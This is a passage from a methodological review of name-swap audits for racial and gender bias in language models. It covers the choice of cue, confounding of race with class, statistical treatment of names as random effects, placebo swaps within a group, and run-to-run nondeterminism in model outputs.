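The dialect comparison is also less clean than the others, because the White version is the same question in standard English rather than a White dialect. But dialect cannot fully explain the reversals, because the gender comparisons did not use it and also reversed in eight of nine combinations, again mostly by very small amounts.

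Tonneau and colleagues calculate that an audit using a single cue would disagree with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but this offers limited reassurance because three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were name lists, which helped determine the majority.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) also found, in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, that the choice of cue changes the conclusion. They collected 10.5 million answers from seven models and compared groups by age, gender and race on eight tasks, making 24 comparisons. With a name in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), one comparison showed a significant difference. With a label in the user's message, such as "I am" followed by the group, twenty did. Part of that gap arises because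 the labels included "non-binary", which no name can clearly signal. Models may also treat a stated label as a request for tailored advice.

The direction of the difference also depended on how race was signalled. One task asked models to judge whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly. When real earlier conversations signalled the user's race, the models tended to agree with Reddit's verdict more often for Black users than for White users. When race was stated as a label, they tended to agree more often for White users.

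### The whole bundle

Real applicants' names, like those used in studies, can signal class as well as race. A lender's model that marks down Lakisha Washington because it associates her name with growing up poor has still marked her down for her name. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that race is better understood as a collection of elements than as one fixed trait. On that view, the class associations of a Black name may be part of what a study of racial discrimination should measure.

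Crabtree and colleagues describe two positions on whether to adjust for the class that a name signals. If assumptions about class are part of how racial discrimination works, adjusting for class removes part of the effect under study. If the researcher wants the effect of race apart from class, the class signal is a flaw and the study needs better names. They don't regard either position as definitively right, and the choice depends on the question. A company deciding whether to use a model needs to know whom the model will turn down, which doesn't require separating race from class. The law may not require it either. American employment law, for instance, allows claims against practices that disadvantage a racial group even when the employer didn't intend to discriminate, though employers can defend a practice that the job requires.

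The reply applies only to people with names like those in the audit, and many Black applicants have names that don't signal race. The cause of the name effect also matters to anyone who wants to fix the problem. If a model penalises signs of poverty, it will penalise poor White applicants too, and hiding names won't stop it from reacting to addresses and schools.

Some philosophers and statisticians have asked whether race can count as a cause in an experiment, since nobody can change a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid this problem by studying what the decision-maker perceives instead of the trait itself. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends name experiments on slightly different grounds. He argues that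 the name matters only as a signal of race, so in principle a different signal should reveal the same effect. The experiments with several cues count against this prediction, at least for the models and tasks they tested. Weinberger also concedes that his account provides no way to separate race from class.

Gender is also harder to vary on its own when a case contains more than a name. Weinberger describes a restaging of a 2016 presidential debate with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, both copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. People judge a smile differently in a man and a woman, so the copied gestures did not keep the same meaning. A name on a résumé is easier to change in isolation, provided the rest of the text doesn't suggest a gender.

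### Separating race from class and from the cue

Different comparisons answer different questions:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Typical Black and White names, no details about class | Do people with these names get different answers on the same case? |
| Names that the model places in the same class | Does a gap remain when the names suggest similar backgrounds? |
| Every name with every stated class background | Does the gap depend on class, and how much does class matter by itself? |
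| Names, labels and other cues | Does the gap appear however the model learns the group? |

Suppose a model approves 70% of loan files with White names and 64% of the same files with Black names. The researcher then crosses race with class by adding a line that says the applicant's parents are either lawyers or cleaners, and tests both versions with every name. If approval is now 72% for White names and 71% for Black names among the children of lawyers, and 62% and 61% among the children of cleaners, the racial gap has shrunk from six points to one. The original gap probably arose because the model associated Black names with poorer backgrounds. If the gap had stayed at six points in both versions, class would be an unlikely explanation.

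This works only if the added line replaces the impression that the name gives. In the survey by Crabtree and colleagues, stating a degree often failed to do that, so the researcher should check what class the model assigns to each applicant after the line is added. Even then, the remaining one-point gap may understate the effect of race. If a model infers poverty because it has identified an applicant as Black, the five points that disappeared are also an effect of race.

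Using several cues helps show whether an effect is specific to names. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue separately instead of pooling them, and checking how often the model infers the group from each cue. Suppose a label produces a gap and names do not. If the model rarely recognised the group from the names, the name study was too weak a test of how it treats that group. If it recognised the group from both the label and the names, the difference more likely comes from something else about the cues, such as the class that a name suggests or the way a label can read as a request for tailored advice.

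## Names as a sample from a group

A study that compares ten Black names with ten White names measures how a model treats those twenty names, but the researcher usually wants to draw a conclusion about Black and White names in general. Two other lists of ten names might have produced a different gap, even if every name on them suggested the same class and age.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

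Psychologists met this problem in experiments with words, where a result that is significant for the chosen words may not hold for the class of words they come from. Coleman raised it in 1964, and a 1973 paper by Clark made it widely known as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment of Coleman's. Suppose people do some task, such as spelling, equally well with nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, and the nouns happen to be slightly easier. Another picks a different set in which the verbs happen to be easier. Each tests many people, and both get significant results, in opposite directions. Both results would probably hold up if the experimenters tested new people on the same words, but neither is true of nouns and verbs in general.

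Both experimenters treated the words as a fixed effect, so their conclusions cover only the words they used. To generalize to all nouns and verbs, they should have treated the words as a random effect, a sample that could have contained other words.

In *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, Chang and Lane (2016) stress Clark's point that if an analysis ignores variation between words, the probability of a false positive approaches certainty as the number of participants grows. This happens because two lists of words are never exactly equal in difficulty, and a large enough experiment will detect any difference.

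In *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, Frossard and Renaud (2020) give a deliberately silly example in which many laboratories time people's reactions to pictures. Each laboratory then compares the times for pictures whose files have an odd number of bytes with the times for those with an even number. With enough participants, almost every laboratory would find a significant difference, half in each direction.

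Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, applied the argument to research on race, where participants often respond to pictures of particular Black and White people. Few of those studies accounted for the choice of pictures. In a name study, names replace the pictures and the model's answers replace the participants. Answers are so easy to collect that a researcher can gather enough to make a trivial difference between two lists statistically significant.

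Chang and Lane use invented ratings of ice cream and cake to show that the usual analysis misses differences between flavours. Three people rate three flavours of ice cream, and three others rate three flavours of cake. There are two versions of the data. In both, ice cream averages 6.2 and cake 4.1, and each person's average rating is the same across versions, so a test on those averages gives p = 0.024 both times. In the first version, all the ice creams score between 6.0 and 6.3 and all the cakes between 4.0 and 4.3. In the second, the cakes score 2.0, 2.3 and 8.0, so one cake ties with the best ice cream. An analysis that treats both people and flavours as samples still gives p = 0.024 for the first version, but p = 0.384 for the second.

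A balanced design, which puts every name into every case, cancels differences between cases but not differences between names. Chang and Lane call it a common error to believe that such a design solves the problem.

Ball and colleagues found the same problem in tests of GPT-4, now an old model. They asked it to count how often a word appeared in a list of twenty words. It was right for 48.2% of 500 lists made up of "mango" and "peach", but for only 29.6% of 500 lists made up of "airedale" and "aspidistra". The usual margin of error on the first figure is about 4.4 points, but this covers only the variation between lists of the same two words. It is therefore a lower bound on the uncertainty about GPT-4's ability to count words in general.

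### The error that more prompts cannot reduce

The formula for the standard error of a group contrast, given near the start, includes a term for names, 2N/k. Write τ for the typical spread of name effects within a group, so that τ² is N, and J for the number of names per group, which was k. The average effect of J independently chosen names has variance τ²/J. The group contrast is the difference between two such averages, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so

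*variance from the choice of names = τ²/J + τ²/J = 2τ²/J*

Now suppose the model answers M prompts under each name. Let σ² be the variance of answers under the same name, after differences between cases have cancelled. Ignoring the smaller terms for cases and wordings, the variance of the contrast is

*2τ²/J + 2σ²/(JM)*

More prompts increase M and shrink the second part towards zero, but they leave the first part unchanged.

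If scores for names within a group have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the study uses ten names per group, the choice of names adds 2 × 1²/10 = 0.2 to the variance of the estimated gap between groups. That alone gives a standard error of 0.45 points and a 95% interval of about ±0.9 points. A researcher could not reliably distinguish a true gap of half a point from zero, even by sending more prompts with the same names. Halving the interval would require forty names per group.

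The next table shows how often such a study would find a significant gap if the true group effect were zero. It assumes that σ is 20 points and that the researcher treats every answer as independent.

| Prompts per name | Standard error the researcher reports | Actual standard error | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 70% |
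| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 90% |

The intended rate is 5%. With 100 prompts per name, the mistake hardly matters because ordinary noise hides the differences between names, but it becomes serious at the scale of current audits.

Those audits vary widely in how many names they use. Morla and colleagues use five names for each combination of race and gender, while the hiring audit *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses forty first names for each. If τ is 1 point, a comparison between White men and Black women has a 95% interval of at least ±1.2 points with five names per group and at least ±0.4 points with forty.

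A study with one name per group can't estimate τ at all. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that an experiment needs several examples of a category whenever the examples might differ.

The limit exists because researchers reuse a short list of names. Bhetwal and colleagues instead drew two names at random from lists of popular names for every set of 30 sentences. With 2,000 draws per model, the number of names grows with the number of prompts, so the error from names shrinks too.

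### Analyses that treat names as a sample

The simplest remedy is to average all the answers under each name and compare the two sets of averages with an ordinary t-test. Ten names per group then provide twenty observations, however many answers go into each average. This works well when every name appears in the same cases.

A mixed-effects model serves the same purpose when the data are less tidy. It combines fixed effects, such as the group contrast, with random effects, such as the individual names. The model treats each name's effect as a draw from a bell curve around its group's average and estimates the curve's width, τ, from the data. The standard error of the group contrast then includes the spread between names. The model can also include random effects for cases and for the language models under test, and it can be fitted when some answers are missing.

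The random effects have to match the comparison. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 60 Japanese résumés under twelve female and twelve male first names, all with the surname Sato. Résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.121 to 0.203). The analysis included a random effect for each female–male pair of names. This term shifts the scores for both names in a pair by the same amount, so it cancels out of the difference between them. To allow for a gender gap that varies from pair to pair, the analysis also needs a random effect for the gap itself, known as a random slope.

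The finding probably holds despite the omission. With twelve pairs, the interval would include zero only if the gap varied between pairs by about a quarter of a point or more, which is one and a half times its average size.

In other cases the choice of random effects has changed the conclusion. Frossard and Renaud mention a study of make-up and hormone levels whose authors retracted it solely because they had used the simpler kind of random effect. Adding every possible random effect isn't safe either, because structures that were too simple or too complex gave unreliable results in Frossard and Renaud's simulations.

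### Clustering on names

Another approach keeps an ordinary regression but changes how the standard error is calculated. The usual formula treats 1,000 answers under the name Emily as independent. A clustered standard error first adds up the differences between Emily's answers and the regression's predictions. If the language model tends to score that name high, most of these differences are positive, so their total is large and the standard error grows.

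The result depends on what the researcher uses as clusters. In Kong's study of search scores, swapping names of different races changed the scores slightly more than swapping names of the same race. In one set of data, this difference had a p-value below 0.001 with clustering by profession but 0.049 with clustering by pair of names. Even the second figure may be too low, as Kong notes, because the same name appears in many pairs. (The fourteen-model hiring audit by Gao and colleagues clusters on job postings, which leaves the spread between names out of its intervals.)

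Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026) cites simulations that recommend a correction below about 30 clusters, and an audit with ten names per group has only 20. A common correction is the wild cluster bootstrap, which works out how large a contrast the data could produce if there were no group effect:

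1. Fit the regression with the group contrast forced to zero, and record how far each answer lies from its prediction.
2. Toss a coin for each name. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of every deviation under that name.
3. Add the deviations back to the predictions. This creates an artificial dataset with no group effect, in which answers under the same name still resemble one another.
4. Estimate the group contrast in the artificial data and divide it by its clustered standard error.
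5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets in which this ratio is at least as far from zero as in the real data.

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* used 22 tasks, rather than names, as clusters. The bootstrap raised the p-value of its main result from 0.0002 to 0.0018. The result remained significant, but one with an initial p-value of 0.01 might not have after a similar correction.

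The method can also fail when residuals vary too little within clusters. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students using AI for mathematics, got p-values close to 1 for two data sets for this reason and treated them as uninformative. Very short lists of names limit the p-value too. With three names per group, six coin tosses have only 64 possible outcomes, so the p-value can hardly fall below 0.03 however large the gap is. A permutation test, which reshuffles the group labels among the names, has a similar limit.

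### An audit with 36 names

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports results with and without clustering on names. Language models read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The 36 names covered six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma), with three women's and three men's names for each. Each round of the audit sent a model 5,400 prompts per pitch, so every name appeared 150 times with each pitch.

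Facchini gave GPT-4.1 identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, and tested whether nine effects on the amount invested had changed. Four of the changes were significant when each answer counted as a separate observation, but none was significant when answers were clustered by name. The table shows those four changes in standard deviations of the amount invested. Both columns of p-values are corrected for testing nine comparisons.

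| Effect | 2025 | 2026 | p, counting answers | p, clustering on names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| French rather than White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | below 0.001 | 0.131 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| British rather than US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.049 | 0.609 |

The multiple-testing correction accounts for part of the contrast between the two columns. Without it, the changes for French names (p = 0.015) and Chinese universities (p = 0.039) would still be significant with clustering on names. A joint test of all nine effects, also clustered on names, gave p = 0.005. These results are good evidence that GPT-4.1's pattern of answers changed over the year, but they are not enough to say which effect changed.

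Clustering on names is essential for the French effect, which rests on only six French and six White American names, but it is less important for the university effects. Every name appeared with every university, so differences in investment between names cancel out when universities are compared. Facchini therefore describes clustering on names as conservative for the university effects. The preference for elite universities clearly does not depend on a few names, since it was positive for at least 34 of the 36 names in 14 of the 16 rounds that used the main pitch.

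Treating names as the unit also means the audit can detect only larger effects. The minimum detectable change in one of the origin effects is 0.16 to 0.17 standard deviations when counting answers but 0.26 to 0.35 when clustering on names.

Even these figures may be too optimistic. The six names of each origin share three surnames (Smith, Johnson and Williams for the White Americans), so if a model responds to surnames, the six names provide less information than six independent draws. Clustering also cannot correct for a trait that most names on a list share. GPT-4o generated the names, and Facchini did not check how people perceive them. Michel and Françoise were most popular in France in the 1940s, so the French founders may seem older than Jake and Molly.

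### How much names differ

How much this matters depends on τ, which researchers can estimate from their own data. Averages for individual names would differ somewhat by chance even if the model treated all names alike, so researchers subtract the variance expected from chance from the observed variance.

In Facchini's 2025 data, the average investment typically differed by 4,643 euros between names of the same origin and gender, while chance alone would produce a difference of 2,677 euros. This gives τ = √(4,643² − 2,677²), or about 3,800 euros. The same calculation for 2026 gives about 2,900 euros.

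With six names per origin, a τ of 3,800 euros adds a standard error of about 2,200 euros to any gap between two origins, and more prompts would not remove it. Including this error widens the 95% interval on a gap in 2025 from about ±0.08 to ±0.15 standard deviations. The interval for the French advantage of 0.30 still excludes zero. The intervals for the advantages of 0.10 for Han Chinese names and 0.09 for Latinx names excluded zero when they reflected only the variation among answers, but they now include it, so these advantages could be due to the choice of names.

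A cruder check is to repeat the analysis with each name left out in turn. In Facchini's data, dropping one name moved an origin effect by up to 0.19 standard deviations. At least one effect changed sign in 13 of the 16 rounds, though only effects of 0.10 or less did so. Morla and colleagues ran the same check to show that no single name accounted for their results. The check can reveal one extreme name, but it doesn't show how the results would differ with five different names, because each repetition keeps most of the original list.

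In other settings, the choice of names may matter much less. Tonneau and colleagues found that three lists with few names in common changed the models' answers in nearly the same way. This is weak evidence that τ is small, because the results for Black and White names were just as similar to each other. If τ is close to zero, even a short list of names can be enough, and the usual standard error is nearly right.

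Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with words. They found that ignoring the variation between words or between people could, in extreme cases, raise the false-positive rate to ten or more times the intended level. But when words differed little, the corrections Clark had recommended were too strict and would have missed real effects. Researchers therefore have reason to measure this variation rather than assume it is large or negligible.

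However, a small sample of names gives an imprecise estimate of how much results vary between names. With five names in each of two groups, the 95% interval for the spread of the name averages runs from about two thirds of the estimate to almost twice it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, acknowledge that using five names for each combination of race and gender limits what they can conclude about individual names, even with random effects for names. Finding no variation among ten names does not show that there is none in the wider population of names.

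### When names can count as fixed

Most name studies can treat names as a random effect under Frossard and Renaud's condition, which is that the researcher could have chosen other stimuli and wants the conclusion to cover them. Chang and Lane's definition is stricter because it requires random selection, and researchers usually pick names by hand for how clearly they signal a group. Even under the looser condition, the conclusion extends only to names that would have passed the same selection. For example, a list of distinctively Black names supports a claim about such names, but not about the names of Black Americans in general.

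Researchers can treat names as fixed when their conclusion concerns only the names in the study. Someone called Lakisha Washington who wants to know whether a model penalises her name doesn't need a sample of other names. A company can rerun the same list on each new version of a model to see whether the gap on that list has changed. A fixed list can also disprove a vendor's claim that names never affect a model's answers, because one reliable difference between any two names is enough.

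The same applies when a study includes every name in the population of interest, such as the names of all the applicants in a company's files. The names are not a sample, so there is no sampling error from names to estimate.

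## Placebo swaps within a group

Audits often compare the effect of changing a name with the effect of running the same prompt again. If replacing Greg with Jamal changes more verdicts than asking about Greg twice, the name matters. But this doesn't show that race matters, because replacing Greg with Todd might have changed just as many.

A placebo swap replaces a name with another from the same group. The new name still has different letters and may give a slightly different impression of age or class, but the group stays the same, just as a placebo in a drug trial leaves out only the active ingredient.

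Suppose that rerunning the same prompts changes 4% of a model's hiring verdicts, replacing Greg with Todd changes 9%, and replacing Greg with Jamal changes 10%. The Black name seems to account for 6 percentage points when compared with the rerun, but only 1 point when compared with the placebo swap from Greg to Todd. With so few names, that 1-point difference could easily be due to chance.

A proper test uses several names from each group in the same cases. For every pair of names within a group, the researcher averages the difference in answers over all the cases. The distribution of these averages shows how much answers can differ between two names when group is not the reason. The researcher then does the same for pairs from different groups and checks whether those differences are larger.

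Comparing only the size of the differences can miss a real group effect. Suppose names typically lie 1 point from their group's average and the two groups differ by half a point. Without noise, the average squared difference between two names is 2 within a group and 2.25 between groups, because the group effect adds only its square, 0.25. The direction of the differences is more informative, since a group effect pushes most of them the same way.

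### The permutation test over names

A permutation test takes direction into account by comparing the real groups with every other way of grouping the same names:

1. Average all the answers under each name.
2. Calculate the group contrast, such as the average for the White names minus the average for the Black names.
3. List every way of dividing the names into two sets of the original sizes, and calculate the contrast for each.
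4. The p-value is the share of these splits, including the real one, whose contrast is at least as far from zero as the real one.

If group makes no difference, the real split is no more likely than any other to give an extreme contrast. The number of names limits how small the p-value can be. Even when the real split gives the largest contrast, the split with its two sides exchanged is equally extreme, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of splits.

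| Names per group | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

A study therefore needs at least four names per group to reach the 0.05 level, however many prompts it uses. Five are enough for a single comparison but may not be for several. For example, a researcher who compares seven groups with White men would normally need a p-value of about 0.007 (0.05 divided by 7) for the clearest difference, and five names per group can't quite produce a p-value that low.

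A significant result shows that the two lists of names differ by more than a random regrouping would explain. That difference could still come from the class or age the names suggest rather than race. The names within each group also need to be reasonably varied, because five near-identical White names would make the placebo differences too small and an ordinary gap between the groups look unusually large.

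### The Greg Baker result

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews asked four open models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10 in six acute cases. In one condition, only the name indicated the patient's race and sex. Each of the eight groups had two names, and each model gave 30 ratings per name. The researchers compared the other seven groups with White men.

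One model, Google's gemma3 12B, rated all seven groups slightly higher than White men, by between 0.03 and 0.12 points. These are its average ratings for the 16 names:

| Group | First name on the list | Second name on the list |
|---|---|---|
| White men | Greg Baker 7.67 | Todd Walsh 7.77 |
| White women | Emily Walsh 7.83 | Allison Baker 7.77 |
| Black men | Jamal Washington 7.77 | DeShawn Jefferson 7.73 |
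| Black women | Lakisha Washington 7.77 | Tamika Jefferson 7.83 |
| Hispanic men | Jose Hernandez 7.73 | Luis Garcia 7.77 |
| Hispanic women | Maria Hernandez 7.83 | Guadalupe Garcia 7.83 |
| Asian men | Wei Zhang 7.83 | Hiroshi Tanaka 7.73 |
| Asian women | Mei Chen 7.83 | Yuki Tanaka 7.77 |

The apparent shift comes almost entirely from Greg Baker, who has the lowest average rating of any name. The researchers compared the first name listed for each of the other groups with Greg Baker and the second with Todd Walsh. The other groups scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker on average, and no rating in those pairs was lower than his. They scored only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh, with 3.8% of ratings above his and 2.9% below. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the study, gemma3 would have seemed to take everyone else's pain more seriously, whereas using only Todd Walsh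 would have shown almost no difference.

In the table, two names from the same group (a placebo swap) differ by 0.058 points on average, and two names from different groups differ by 0.055. Swapping names across groups therefore made no more difference than swapping them within a group.

The permutation test gives a similar result for the largest gap, in which Hispanic women scored 0.117 points higher than White men. Young and Matthews treated the 60 pairs of ratings as the units of analysis and report a p-value of 0.015 for this gap before correcting for the seven comparisons, and 0.103 after. With names as the units, there are only six possible splits. The real split and its mirror image give a gap of 0.117 and the other four give 0.05, so the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. The data can't show whether gemma3 treats Hispanic women's names differently in general.

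They also do not prove that gemma3 has a quirk about the name Greg Baker. Young and Matthews say they did not formally test the differences between names, and they call their explanation a hypothesis. Baker's 30 ratings total only three points less than Todd Walsh's, and gemma3 changed its rating in about 7% of reruns. Some name also has to come last, and there is a one in eight chance that it would be one of the two reference names.

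A second model shows a similar pattern. Ministral-3 rated Black men 0.083 points higher than White men, but Jamal Washington and Greg Baker both averaged 7.53. The whole gap came from the other two names, DeShawn Jefferson at 7.67 and Todd Walsh at 7.50.

### Variation with no consistent direction

*Bias in the Tails* describes how names can change the way a model presents a résumé without consistently favouring any group. Four models released in 2024 wrote nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés, each matched to real job advertisements. Every résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. The first three sentences of a summary had to report facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant's experience suited the job. The summaries almost never mentioned the name.

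The factual sentences changed little with the name, but the fourth sentence sometimes changed noticeably. In a summary for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote that the applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff". When the name was a Black man's, it listed staff management and fiscal accountability. A classifier that scores how active and in charge a person sounds, from 0 to 1, gave the first version 0.08 and the second 0.90.

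To separate such changes from noise, the researchers ran each prompt twice under the same name and set the threshold at the difference that only 5% of these reruns exceeded. In the three open models, changing the name produced differences above this threshold 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as rerunning did for several of the groups. GPT-4o-mini stayed close to the rerun rate. The large changes went in both directions about equally often.

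The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. The table covers 5,000 sets of eight names, with summaries written by Gemma. A flip occurs when one of two names on the same résumé scores at least 6 and the other scores lower than 6.

| What the judge saw | Sets with scores 2 or more points apart (GPT-4o-mini / Gemma) | Flip rate (GPT-4o-mini / Gemma) |
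|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.4% / 8.1% | 5.6% / 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 14.0% / 20.6% | 8.8% / 10.2% |
| Full summary | 5.9% / 8.3% | 4.4% / 4.4% |

When the judges read the original résumés, average scores differed slightly but significantly between groups, with White men lowest. When they read only the fourth sentence, the group differences were negligible, but the scores for a single résumé varied much more. An audit that compared only group averages would have missed this variation.

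The study's baseline is a rerun under the same name, so it can't show that the name's group matters. Each résumé was tested with only one name per group, so there was no swap within a group to serve as a placebo. The researchers argue that the demographic contrast drives the large changes, because pairs of names from the same race produced them less often than pairs from different races in seven of eight tests. But everyone of the same race had the same surname, such as Washington for Black applicants and Schwartz for White ones. A swap within a race changed only the first name, while a swap between races changed both names, so large changes may have been more common between races simply because more of the text changed. The researchers had forty first names for each group and could have tested this by running the same résumé under two names from one group.

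### Whether arbitrary variation is a harm

*Bias in the Tails* treats such variation as harmful even though no group loses on average. It appeals to counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, under which a decision about someone should be the same as if that person had belonged to a different group. Placebo swaps complicate this argument. If replacing Greg with Todd changes a score as much as replacing Greg with Jamal, the model reacts to names in general. That is still a fault, since an applicant's name is irrelevant to the job, but it isn't specific to race.

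They also cite Creel and Hellman (2022), who take a narrower position. Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions are not of special moral concern in themselves but become so when many institutions use the same algorithm, because one person may then lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason.

By that standard, a model's persistent reaction to a particular name is worse than run-to-run noise. Noise changes from one application to the next, but a model that consistently marks down Greg Baker would do so at every company that uses it. The variation in *Bias in the Tails* looks more like noise. In 72 to 88% of the sets where changing the name caused a large shift, a rerun under the same name did too. Changing the name seems mostly to add variation in cases where the model's output was already unstable.

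Arbitrary variation can still affect groups unequally. In that study, the pairs that most frequently showed large changes often included Hispanic and Asian names. If an employer interviews only the few highest-scoring applicants, a group whose scores vary more can get more or fewer interviews than another group with the same average score.

The distinction also affects the remedy. Averaging several runs reduces noise but does not remove a model's lasting quirk about a particular name. Hiding names removes both kinds of name effect, provided the decision doesn't require the name.

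### Other placebos

Some placebos change a detail other than the name. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five recent models to rank four copies of the same application and allowed ties. In some sets, the names signalled four different races. In others, all four names came from the same group, and the copies differed only in a hobby or a comparable neighbourhood. The models ranked all four copies equally in every set of both kinds. Without the placebo, the ties between races might have looked like a special effort to be fair about race. Researchers have to choose the detail carefully, though, since golf and boxing may suggest different social classes.

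A rare or invented word tests whether a model reacts to unfamiliar text, which matters because Black names are often rarer than White ones. Kong's invented strings of letters, which changed search scores about as much as real names did, served this purpose. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, included a similar check in a small pilot of a clinical agent, which makes a series of decisions about each patient. They changed a one-line description of the patient in four cases and counted how many of 24 decisions changed:

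| Change to the description | Decisions changed, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| None (identical rerun) | 5 |
| Different eye colour | 2 |
| Invented word for a nationality | 1 |
| Five demographic changes, such as race or insurance | 0 to 6 |

Rerunning the cases without a swap changed more decisions than either placebo did, and more than all but one of the demographic swaps. With one answer per version and four patients, the counts are too noisy to rank. The reference version also used a differently worded prompt for the prescribing step, which affected two of the six decisions for each patient. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about bias from the pilot, but they point out that without the rerun, the 6 changes for a Black woman on Medicaid would have looked like a finding.

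A researcher can test the statistical analysis by dividing names from a single group into two pseudo-groups and comparing them as if they were real groups. Ten White names can form two groups of five in 126 ways. Since no demographic difference exists, only about 5% of these comparisons should be significant at the 0.05 level. If 30% are, the analysis probably understates the uncertainty. The percentage is only a rough guide because the 126 comparisons reuse the same ten names.

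Vohra and Ravikiran included pseudo-groups to estimate their false-positive rate, using applications of different quality under names from one group. They report that the models never tied these candidates, but they don't give the gap between the pseudo-groups, which the estimate requires. Names within a group were nearly interchangeable for those models and tasks, so the gap was probably small. In their regression, the typical spread between names was only 0.004 standard deviations, and leaving out any one of the 40 names changed no main result by more than 0.02.

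## Run-to-run variation in a model's answers

A model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. Most of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks words partly at random. The rest comes from how computers do arithmetic, and researchers who use a hosted model usually can't switch that part off.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how much the draw favours high-scoring tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent choosing among four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The agent picks the first action 64% of the time at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. At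 a temperature of 0, the software skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token.

One different token can alter everything after it, because the model predicts each token from the text so far. A one-word verdict has little or no later text to alter. If the model writes out its reasoning first, or takes a series of actions, an early difference can lead to a different decision.

Many audits use a temperature of 0, and this also affects which name effects they can detect. Suppose the probability of a one-word "yes" is 0.49 under one name and 0.51 under another. At a temperature of 1, the model answers yes about equally often for both names, but at 0 it always answers no for the first and yes for the second. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.90, the model always answers yes for both names at 0, so the audit misses a large effect. An audit should therefore use the same temperature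 as the system it assesses.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 plus 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A token's score comes from a huge number of such additions. A different order shifts the score very slightly, which is enough to change the answer when two tokens are almost tied.

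Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects the common explanation that the order varies because graphics processors run many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time, and generating text normally involves no step that depends on which calculation finishes first.

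Run-to-run variation arises because providers process requests from many users together in batches. To save time, the software orders its additions partly according to batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The same prompt sent twice may therefore get different answers because other people were using the service.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the relevant software routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new versions were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process a batch of requests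 in a separate test with a smaller model.

According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), software for running models has begun to adopt such routines. It also cites Yuan and colleagues (2025), who showed that answers at temperature 0 depend on the number and type of processors and on numerical precision. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes temperature 0 as unreliable for this reason, and *LLM-42* (2026) proposes another way to make answers repeatable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the arithmetic shifts the probabilities, so it may affect answers at higher temperatures too.

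This noise is mostly harmless in a name study if it affects all names alike. It becomes a confound if the researcher sends all the prompts with White names in the morning and all those with Black names in the evening, when the server may be busier or the provider may have updated the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend sending the prompts in random order and recording the time of each request.

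### The instability floor

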